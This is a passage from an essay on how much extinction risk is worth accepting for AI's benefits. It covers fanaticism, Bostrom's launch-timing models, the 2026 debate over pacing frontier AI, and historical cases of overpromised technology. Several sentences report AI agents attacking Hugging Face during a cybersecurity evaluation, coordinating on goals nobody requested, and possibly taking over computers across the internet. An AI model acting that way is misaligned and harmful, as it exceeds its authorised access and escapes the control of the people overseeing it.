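| A hundred times as high | 99% | 99% |

The cutoff more than doubles if the ceiling is only 10% higher. Once the ceiling has doubled, it hardly matters whether γ is 2 or 3. The acceptable risk then depends almost entirely on how good the new benefits would be. Muehlhauser says people cannot imagine this, and if he is right, they have no way to choose a row of the table.

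Two changes to the assumptions would lower these figures. First, new goods also arrive without AI, as they did throughout the twentieth century. If ordinary progress would double the ceiling in fifty years, the 54% would fall to about 35%. Second, failure could be worse than extinction. If it meant lives as far below zero as the best lives are above it, every cutoff in the table would halve, so the 7.1% would become 3.6%.

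### Pascal's mugging

If we don't know the right ceiling and average over the possible ones, a very unlikely ceiling can justify an enormous risk. Suppose someone with a γ of 2 is almost sure that the ceiling will stay where it is, but gives a one-in-a-million chance that AI will make it ten million times as high. The average ceiling is then about eleven times today's, and the cutoff is 92%, so she would accept a chance of extinction that high because of a possibility she considers almost certainly false.

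Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) shows how someone could exploit it. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far greater reward. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, the mugger need only promise ten quadrillion extra days of happy life to make the expected value of handing over the wallet ten happy days. However small a probability Pascal gives, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it.

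AI differs from the mugger because there are serious reasons to think it could bring large benefits. The comparison applies only to the most extreme possibilities, where the argument for taking the risk depends almost entirely on the size of the promised benefit and hardly at all on evidence. Muehlhauser's claim includes no estimate of the benefits' size, so a reader can fill in whatever number would justify the risk.

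Most people take the mugging as proof that fanatical reasoning is flawed. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, disagrees, although he also feels that it is absurd. In his main example, you have $2,000 to give away. One charity would spend it on bed nets and certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a minute chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that funding this research would allow infinitely many happy lives. If you maximize expected value, you should fund the research and let the person die.

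Wilkinson thinks people's intuitions about such cases are a poor guide because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. This is a reason to distrust the intuitions, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is right. His stronger argument is that every way of rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

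### The price of each way out

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the choice with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 0.1% chance of failing. You agree, and he offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of success. Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the years by ten. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

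There are three ways to respond. You can accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. You can refuse one of the swaps however many years the devil adds, which they call timid. Or you can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas don't pursue this third response, but they find serious problems with the other two.

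Bounded utility is the usual form of timidity, and it explains the refusal neatly. Once the ticket offers so many years that you are close to the ceiling, more years can add almost nothing, so they aren't worth even a small risk. But suppose that ten billion happy years would take you nearly to the ceiling, and someone offers you a choice of two bets on a coin:

- **Bet A:** heads gives you ten billion happy years, and tails gives you an hour of misery.
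- **Bet B:** heads gives you 10^80 happy years, and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery.

With bounded utility, you may have to choose the first option because the extra second of misery outweighs all those extra years, though hardly anyone would choose that way.

A ceiling on the value of the whole world has stranger effects, because the value of helping people then depends on what has happened in other places and times. If many wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be close to its ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson similarly objects that the lives of people in ancient Egypt could affect what someone ought to do today, even though nothing can change those lives now.

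Even a bounded utility function can favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past lives were good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy was real could rank above one that helps everyone if it wasn't. If there was no conspiracy, the world's value is already near the upper bound, so helping everyone adds very little.

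Jones's ceiling avoids some of these problems because it limits only how much utility one person can get from consumption. But it still allows recklessness if a planner adds up everyone's utility, because adding people can raise the total without limit. Even with the value of each life capped, such a planner could accept a tiny chance of creating enough good lives to outweigh any loss.

Another possible answer is to ignore very small probabilities. But any outcome becomes improbable once you describe it in enough detail, so a strict version of the rule would ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. Their version still requires a cutoff, such as one in 100,000. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that fell just below the cutoff would then count for less than a chance of creating one good life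 that fell just above it.

Recklessness has another problem besides its treatment of the dying person. Imagine a game with a half chance of giving you 2 units of utility, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. You would be willing to swap any prize for another go, so the game is better than every result it can produce. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory leads to something similar unless it violates another very plausible principle.

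Reckless people would also value any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite one. If their descendants could either build a splendid utopia or look for a way to achieve infinite value, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search. They would continue even as they became increasingly confident that it would fail.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. He argues that nobody can avoid fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three plausible principles. One of these is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. People who believe in a highest possible value have to deny this principle, but they may be willing to, so the argument is a reason to doubt their view but doesn't refute it.

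Doubt about which theory is right makes fanaticism harder to escape. Suppose you are 99% confident that value has a ceiling and give 1% to a theory on which it has none. If you combine the theories by taking a weighted sum of their values, the total has no ceiling either, and the unlikely theory will determine your choice whenever the stakes are large enough. You could avoid this by acting only on the theory you find most likely, but then you would ignore every other theory, even one you found almost as convincing.

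All the ways out are uncomfortable, and philosophers have not agreed on one. But even a fanatic has less reason to gamble on AI than the 92% cutoff suggests. That figure assumed that the ceiling could rise only if people accepted the risk now. Suppose that going ahead immediately gives an 80% chance of a vastly better future, while a slower, safer route gives a 90% chance of reaching the same future later. If the loss from waiting is small compared with the gain from better odds, the fanatic should take the slower route, because she cares above all about the probability of getting there. A larger benefit doesn't strengthen the case for the faster route, since both routes lead to it.

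## Whether the size of the benefit is a reason to hurry

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation. A patient with severe heart disease has to decide whether to have such an operation and, if so, when. The better the life it could give her, the more risk she should accept rather than never have it. But if surgeons are getting better every year, she may still do well to wait, however good that life would be. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the timing of advanced technology and his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence support different conclusions because they count different people.

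### If people who don't exist yet count

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) opens with an apparent case for speed. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and that energy could one day support enormous numbers of happy lives. Even on Bostrom's cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the galaxies around ours prevents more than ten trillion possible lives.

But he concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose people could use those galaxies for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, while extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about as much as avoiding the whole delay. Doubling the number of people each galaxy could support wouldn't change this, because it would double both losses.

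Even on this impersonal view, some delays are not worthwhile. If waiting a century left the danger from AI unchanged, humanity would lose a century of benefits and remain exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

On the person-affecting view, delay does much more harm, because most people now alive will be dead within a few decades unless medicine improves greatly. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who hold this view have more reason to want speed, and in 2026 he worked out how much more.

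### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for them either. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He then supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, in which case the average person would live another 1,400 years.

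If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years that people already have.

The cutoff depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. With the lifespan of about 150 years that Amodei forecasts, it would be roughly 67%. The 97% cutoff holds only if medicine nearly abolishes ageing, which physics seems to allow but nobody has shown can be done.

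The 97% cutoff also depends on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, and many don't. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 of today's years and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18, so the cutoff falls to 44%.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them at once on tails. Studies in health economics suggest that the value of a life rises with roughly the 0.74th power of its length, which makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much. Without discounting, this lowers the 97% only to about 93%. Returns diminish much less here than Jones assumes they do for money, so Bostrom's results are less cautious than Jones's.

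### How long to wait

Hardly anyone is choosing between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom observes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building it eventually. He therefore adds time to the model. In it, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year while they wait, and safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. He uses the model to find when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths during that year.

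The formula in his appendix gives these results for a risk that starts at 50%, with no discounting and no difference in the quality of life:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The model's optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, and if research makes almost no progress, people would die waiting for a tiny improvement. Under the model, it is therefore best to launch immediately at a 50% risk of extinction when safety research is going badly. This follows from the assumptions, but it shows how far the person-affecting view can depart from ordinary caution. Even when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best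 launch date for people now alive leaves a 19% chance that everyone dies.

### Why a larger prize stops mattering

Even if life after a successful intelligence explosion could be better than anyone can imagine, it doesn't follow that we should hurry towards it. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows why.

Let V be the value of success, and suppose it is so large that a year of present life is negligible beside it. Let p be the risk of extinction if people go ahead now, and s the share of that risk that a year of safety work removes. Let a be the yearly cost of waiting, which combines the chance of dying first with any discounting. The two options are worth:

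- **Going ahead now:** (1 − p) × V
- **Going ahead in a year:** (1 − a) × (1 − p(1 − s)) × V

Both contain V, so it cancels. Waiting gains p × s, the amount by which the risk falls, and loses about a × (1 − p), because some of the people who would have benefited don't live to do so. Waiting is better when the gain exceeds the loss, which is when

p > a ÷ (s + a)

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Going ahead now is worth 50% of V, and going ahead in a year is worth 53.6%, so people should wait. If the risk starts at 10%, the figures are 90% and 88.7%, so they should go ahead now. Neither answer changes if V is a million times larger.

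Bostrom's appendix gives almost the same formula. It replaces s with a rate r that allows for continuous progress. A 10% yearly cut in the risk corresponds to an r of 10.5%. The table compares the two.

| Yearly cost of waiting | Simplified bar | Bar from the appendix | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (2.5% deaths, 3% discounting) | 35% | 34% | 3.6 years |
| 2.5% (deaths only) | 20% | 19% | 9 years |
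| 0.1% (illustrative impersonal case) | 1% | 0.9% | 38 years |

The last row, which is not Bostrom's, takes an impersonal view, on which the survival of humanity matters more than individual deaths during the wait. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first, which the row assumes is 0.1% a year. With the same danger from AI and the same rate of safety progress, the wait lasts four times as long as when only the deaths of people now alive count.

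The cancellation works only once the prize is large. For smaller prizes, Bostrom finds that better lives do favour an earlier launch, but that the effect levels off. His formulas give the following cutoffs with 3% discounting and a 10% yearly cut in the risk:

| Quality of later life compared with now | Now is better than never if the risk is below | Now is better than waiting if the risk is below |
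|---|---|---|
| The same | 44% | 15% |
| Twice as good | 72% | 25% |
| Ten times as good | 94% | 32% |
| A thousand times as good | 99.9% | 34% |

As the expected quality of life rises, the risk cutoff for going ahead *at all* approaches 100%, while the cutoff for going ahead *now* levels off at 34%. Someone who expects life to be a thousand times as good therefore has almost no more reason to hurry than someone who expects it to be ten times as good. This lets people think sensibly about timing without first imagining how good life could become. They need to estimate how fast safety research reduces the risk and what they lose each year by waiting, which is hard but at least concerns the present world.

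Discounting can favour either a later or an earlier launch. If later life is no better than life now, discounting favours a later launch, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that people would be risking their present lives for. If later life is vastly better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want that life to start soon. In the examples above, 3% discounting lowers the bar from 19% to 15% in the first case and raises it from 19% to 34% in the second.

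People online objected that Bostrom's models leave out failures worse than extinction, such as a cruel owner of an obedient system keeping people alive in misery. If failure is as bad as success is good, the size of the benefit still cancels out, but the simplified bar halves, as Jones's cutoffs do, from 20% to 10% when only deaths count.

### Pausing late rather than early

Safety research may progress much faster at some times than at others. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and hope what they learn will carry over. Once they have the system, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the old pace, and then very slow progress.

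Suppose the risk is 40% and there are two years to work on reducing it. Each year of work on weaker systems cuts the remaining risk by 5%, and the first year of work on the actual system halves it. Two years on weaker systems would lower the risk to about 36%, while one year on each would lower it to 19% with no extra delay.

Bostrom therefore advises people to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly, then pause before using it widely. In his more detailed model, the best pause is often a few months or a few years, and it is sometimes worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the productive stage sooner.

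Bostrom also considers what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run another test each time their work has removed a further fifth of the risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing extinction passes a test 80% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system will usually fail repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop when the results are bad.

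Conditions outside the laboratory could also change the best date. A long pause becomes more dangerous if nearly finished systems make it easier to build biological weapons. If doctors learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for it. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and people could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten.

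The weak point of Bostrom's advice is its assumption that the danger comes at launch. A capable system could do serious damage while its makers are still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, before anyone had decided to release them. A company that has rushed to build a capable system ahead of its rivals may also find it hard to pause before launching it, since those rivals are close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that any company's lead is now a few months.

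He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computers would keep improving, so progress after the pause could be more sudden. A short ban might become permanent, or require a police state to enforce it. A leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions avoids most of these problems, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban could last longer and would be harder to end. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

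### Who gains from speed

Many people have far more or fewer years left than the average of 40. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and there is no discounting, the simplified formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to go ahead once the risk is below 50%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it is below 14%. People who are ill or very unhappy have less to lose and may not be able to wait.

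Many people think society should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to have fewer years left. He also considers the opposing view that people who reach 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. This view would give more weight to the young, who have not yet had those years, and would favour a much later date. He thinks old age seems expendable mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

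People also care about each other. A grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, and an adult son may prefer an earlier one for his mother's. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly balance. That may be true of wishes about people already alive, but the grandmother may also want her grandchildren to have children, and Bostrom gives that wish no weight in his calculation.

### Consent and the people left out

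The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

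This is a guess, and people's first answers to strange questions aren't always reliable. Patients do accept risks of more than 1% for operations that would give them far less than a thousand years. But those patients choose for themselves. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that working out which choice would benefit people doesn't settle who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. This answers the objection that the calculation overrides consent. The comparison with surgery is still misleading, because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. A dying person can't opt out of a delay either, which is a reason to prefer a majority decision to a veto.

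Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to draw attention to them. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a defence. Häggström expects readers to remember that superintelligence is like surgery, and when they object, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom told online critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He conceded that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications.

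One critic said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still mind if there are none. A policy that made everyone alive happy but left no descendants would presumably horrify most voters.

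Another critic cited a footnote in the paper where Bostrom says the risk of extinction can also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first option monstrous. Yet the second seems worse if future people matter at all, because in the first the surviving 3% could have children. Bostrom replied that the 97% marks the point at which life expectancy stops rising and doesn't mean that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

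Giving future people even a little weight changes the answer considerably. A commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic model then allows a wait of almost 20 years instead of nine, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

### The 2026 argument over pace

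AI companies were already improving their systems quickly when Bostrom's paper appeared, and the argument about timing soon became practical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents could pursue a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

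Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. He writes that the systems of that time were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current systems are much more informative, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. This is close to Bostrom's argument that safety research achieves more once capable systems exist, but Amodei wants to slow down before superintelligence arrives.

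Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal.

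Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei had insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted tighter limits on the chips China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

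Competition is a better reason to hurry than the size of the benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a reckless rival builds superintelligence first and kills everyone. The yearly loss from waiting then rises from 2.5% to 7.5%, and the simplified bar rises from 20% to 43%. But the rival has the same reason to hurry, so each side makes the other's situation worse by speeding up. An agreement that both sides could verify would remove much of this loss.

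In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the odds depend on what builders and governments do, so people must ask how to build AI as well as whether to. He also announced Anthropic's plans, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* summarises. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

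Critics thought 14 days was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop the car rather than slow down slightly. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

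How much 84 days of safety work would lower the risk depends on how quickly the work progresses. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, 84 days would lower a 20% risk to 19.5%. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, as it might in the burst of progress Bostrom hopes for, 84 days would lower it to about 12%. The 60 to 90 days per generation that Amodei recommends would total 12 to 18 months over six generations, which is much closer to the extra time he asked for in September.

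In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China they were serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

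Someone who shared Lifland's pessimism about safety research but used Bostrom's model would reach the opposite conclusion. If research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, the simplified formula implies that a person who counts only deaths among the living should go ahead at any risk below 56%. In the illustrative impersonal case, it implies waiting until the risk is below about 5%. People who agree about how slow the research is can therefore still disagree about whether to hurry, depending on how much they care about future generations.

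In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. He points out that by racing to set a good example, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

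Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training. In October, the company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, before it sold shares to the public in November, and it kept releasing new products in the meantime. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. None of this shows that the delay was false, and a false statement to investors would have been legally risky. But rivals are unlikely to slow down in return for a pause they can't verify, which is why so much of Amodei's plan depends on the outside evaluators.

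## How promises without limit mislead planning

Calculations about how much risk to take and how long to wait are only as accurate as the estimates people put into them. Someone who expects a benefit without limit may underestimate the danger, forget to ask about the price, excuse harm done in pursuing the benefit, or trust a seller too readily. People can make all these mistakes even when the benefit is real, as they did with atomic energy.

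### Great benefits make dangers look smaller

A technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, as cars are. Usefulness and danger probably go together to some extent, because people tend to ban or abandon anything dangerous and nearly useless. But when psychologists ask people to rate technologies, people usually rate the more beneficial ones as less risky. They see vaccines as beneficial and fairly safe, and cigarettes as risky and of little benefit. Those two judgements are sensible, but the same pattern appears when people disagree about a single technology. Those who see more benefit in chemical plants, for example, tend to see less risk in them.

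In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling of liking or disliking it, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. If this is right, anything that makes a technology more attractive should also make it seem safer, even if the attraction has nothing to do with safety.

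In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including pesticides, air travel and solar power. About half could take as long as they liked, while the others had roughly five seconds per rating, which left little time to reason. Students tended to give lower risk ratings to things they rated as more beneficial. The average correlation between a student's two ratings was −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one. The link was stronger under time pressure, as predicted, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

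The other experiment is closer to the case of AI. Students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only about high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit group read that power stations could produce nuclear energy "in an almost unlimited amount", and read nothing about safety. The low-risk group read that nuclear power had a good safety record. That group's average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about benefits.

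The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

| What people read about | Average change in the other rating, out of 10 |
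|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14, though the theory predicts a rise |
| High risks | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits rose by 0.74 |

Hearing about great benefits made the danger look smaller, by about 0.6 points. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither study shows that feelings cause the effect. People may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

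Nobody in these experiments rated AI, but with AI the mistake would be serious, because the benefits and dangers come from the same capabilities. A system able to compress a century of medical research into a decade could also design weapons. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will cure most diseases should therefore raise their estimate of the damage it could do. Even small errors in estimating the danger can matter, as Jones's simple model showed. But six tenths of a point on a rating scale doesn't convert into a percentage, so nobody can say how far hope has distorted real estimates.

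Enthusiasts can fairly reply that fear distorts judgement at least as much. In the replication, reading about risks lowered people's view of the benefits by more than reading about benefits lowered their view of the risks. Years of warnings about extinction may have led some people to underrate what AI could do for medicine. A benefit can also be a reason to expect less danger, for example if the same AI would help stop a pandemic, but concluding this requires an argument about pandemics, not just a warm feeling about AI.

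### Atomic energy and the missing price

In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford began the experiments in Montreal that showed thorium atoms turning into another element. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde soon measured the energy such changes release and found it was about a million times what the same weight of any known fuel or explosive gives. *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove, 1989) describes how Soddy only gradually came to think about practical uses. By 1908 he was giving popular lectures on the subject. Britain was worried about running out of coal, and he thought atomic energy might one day replace it.

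Soddy (1909), in *The Interpretation of Radium*, speculated that a lost civilisation had once mastered atomic energy and could have thawed the poles and made "the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden". He knew he had only legends to go on, and he admitted that scientists of his day had "no hint of how even to begin the quest". He also imagined that the lost civilisation might have ended through a single mistake that threw the whole world back to the beginning.

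By 1915 Soddy was much gloomier. Sclove reports that he told public audiences atomic power was more likely to bring weapons of mass annihilation than relief from energy shortages. Nobody had yet found a way to release the energy, but Europe was now at war.

Soddy gave no date or price because he had no basis for either, so his vagueness was honest. Vagueness was harder to excuse by 1954, when engineers could build reactors. That year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the American nuclear regulator's history of the phrase, quotes the rest of the passage, in which Strauss also expected the next generation to know famine only from history, travel quickly and with little danger, and live far longer.

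Strauss did not say which kind of reactor would supply the electricity. His defenders later claimed that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms and was then the subject of a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, the NRC historian, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The speech was about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from reactors, Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true, but it had not by the time he died in 1974.

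The president of an electricity company in Cleveland objected at the time that fuel was a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for £20 of a £100 bill, free fuel reduces the bill to £80, and the customer still pays for the power station, the wires and the staff. The problem is worse for nuclear power because reactors are cheap to fuel but very expensive to build. According to US government figures, 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the first estimates. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

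Some costs came decades later. In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for used reactor fuel, and the government agreed to start collecting it in 1998. The government still has no permanent place to put the fuel and has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages.

But the benefits were real. Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity and about two thirds of France's. It has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. Doctors use radioactive tracers in tens of millions of scans a year. Strauss also said that scientists were about to uncover the secret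 of photosynthesis, and chemists using radioactive carbon soon worked out how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. A planner would have been badly wrong to budget for free electricity, but also badly wrong to dismiss the whole subject as hype.

Strauss's phrase probably misled few planners. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion, and a former member of the commission said that nobody took it very seriously. In 1956, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, Strauss himself said it would be foolish to build atomic power stations at full speed just to win a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union. The phrase may have done more harm to the nuclear industry's reputation. In 2003 the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, complained that it had plagued the industry since the early days.

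### Popper and Berlin on perfect ends

A promise of perfection can also change what people are willing to do to one another. Karl Popper discussed this in *Utopia and Violence*, a talk he gave in Brussels in 1947. He starts with an argument that sounds obvious. If an action is rational when it serves some end, then rational politics must first decide what the ideal society is and then work out how to get there.

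He thinks this leads to violence. People can learn from science how to make a plough or a bomb, but not whether to make one, or which ideal society is best. People with different ideals can't always reach agreement through argument, so each group has to convert its rivals or crush them. Building an ideal society also takes a long time, and people's aims are likely to change along the way. If they do, the sacrifices already made may have been for nothing, so the planners are tempted to use propaganda and suppress criticism to stop anyone changing their mind.

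Popper recommends working against concrete evils such as poverty and disease, and leaving people to pursue happiness for themselves. He thinks people agree more easily about evils because those who suffer from them can describe them to others. He says people know ideal goods only from dreams, and that such goods "cannot be discussed, only proclaimed from the housetops".

Popper also thinks it is wrong to make one generation miserable for the lasting happiness of later ones, and that promising greater happiness, or happiness for more generations, does not improve the argument for doing so.

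The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who saw the Russian Revolution as a child in Petrograd, made a related argument in a passage published by The Great Ideas (2022). He says that people who truly believe an ideal society is within reach must think that any sacrifice for it is justified and that only stupid or malicious people could resist. In "A Message to the 21st Century", quoted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2014), he takes up the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and warns that the idealists eventually forget the omelette "and just go on breaking eggs".

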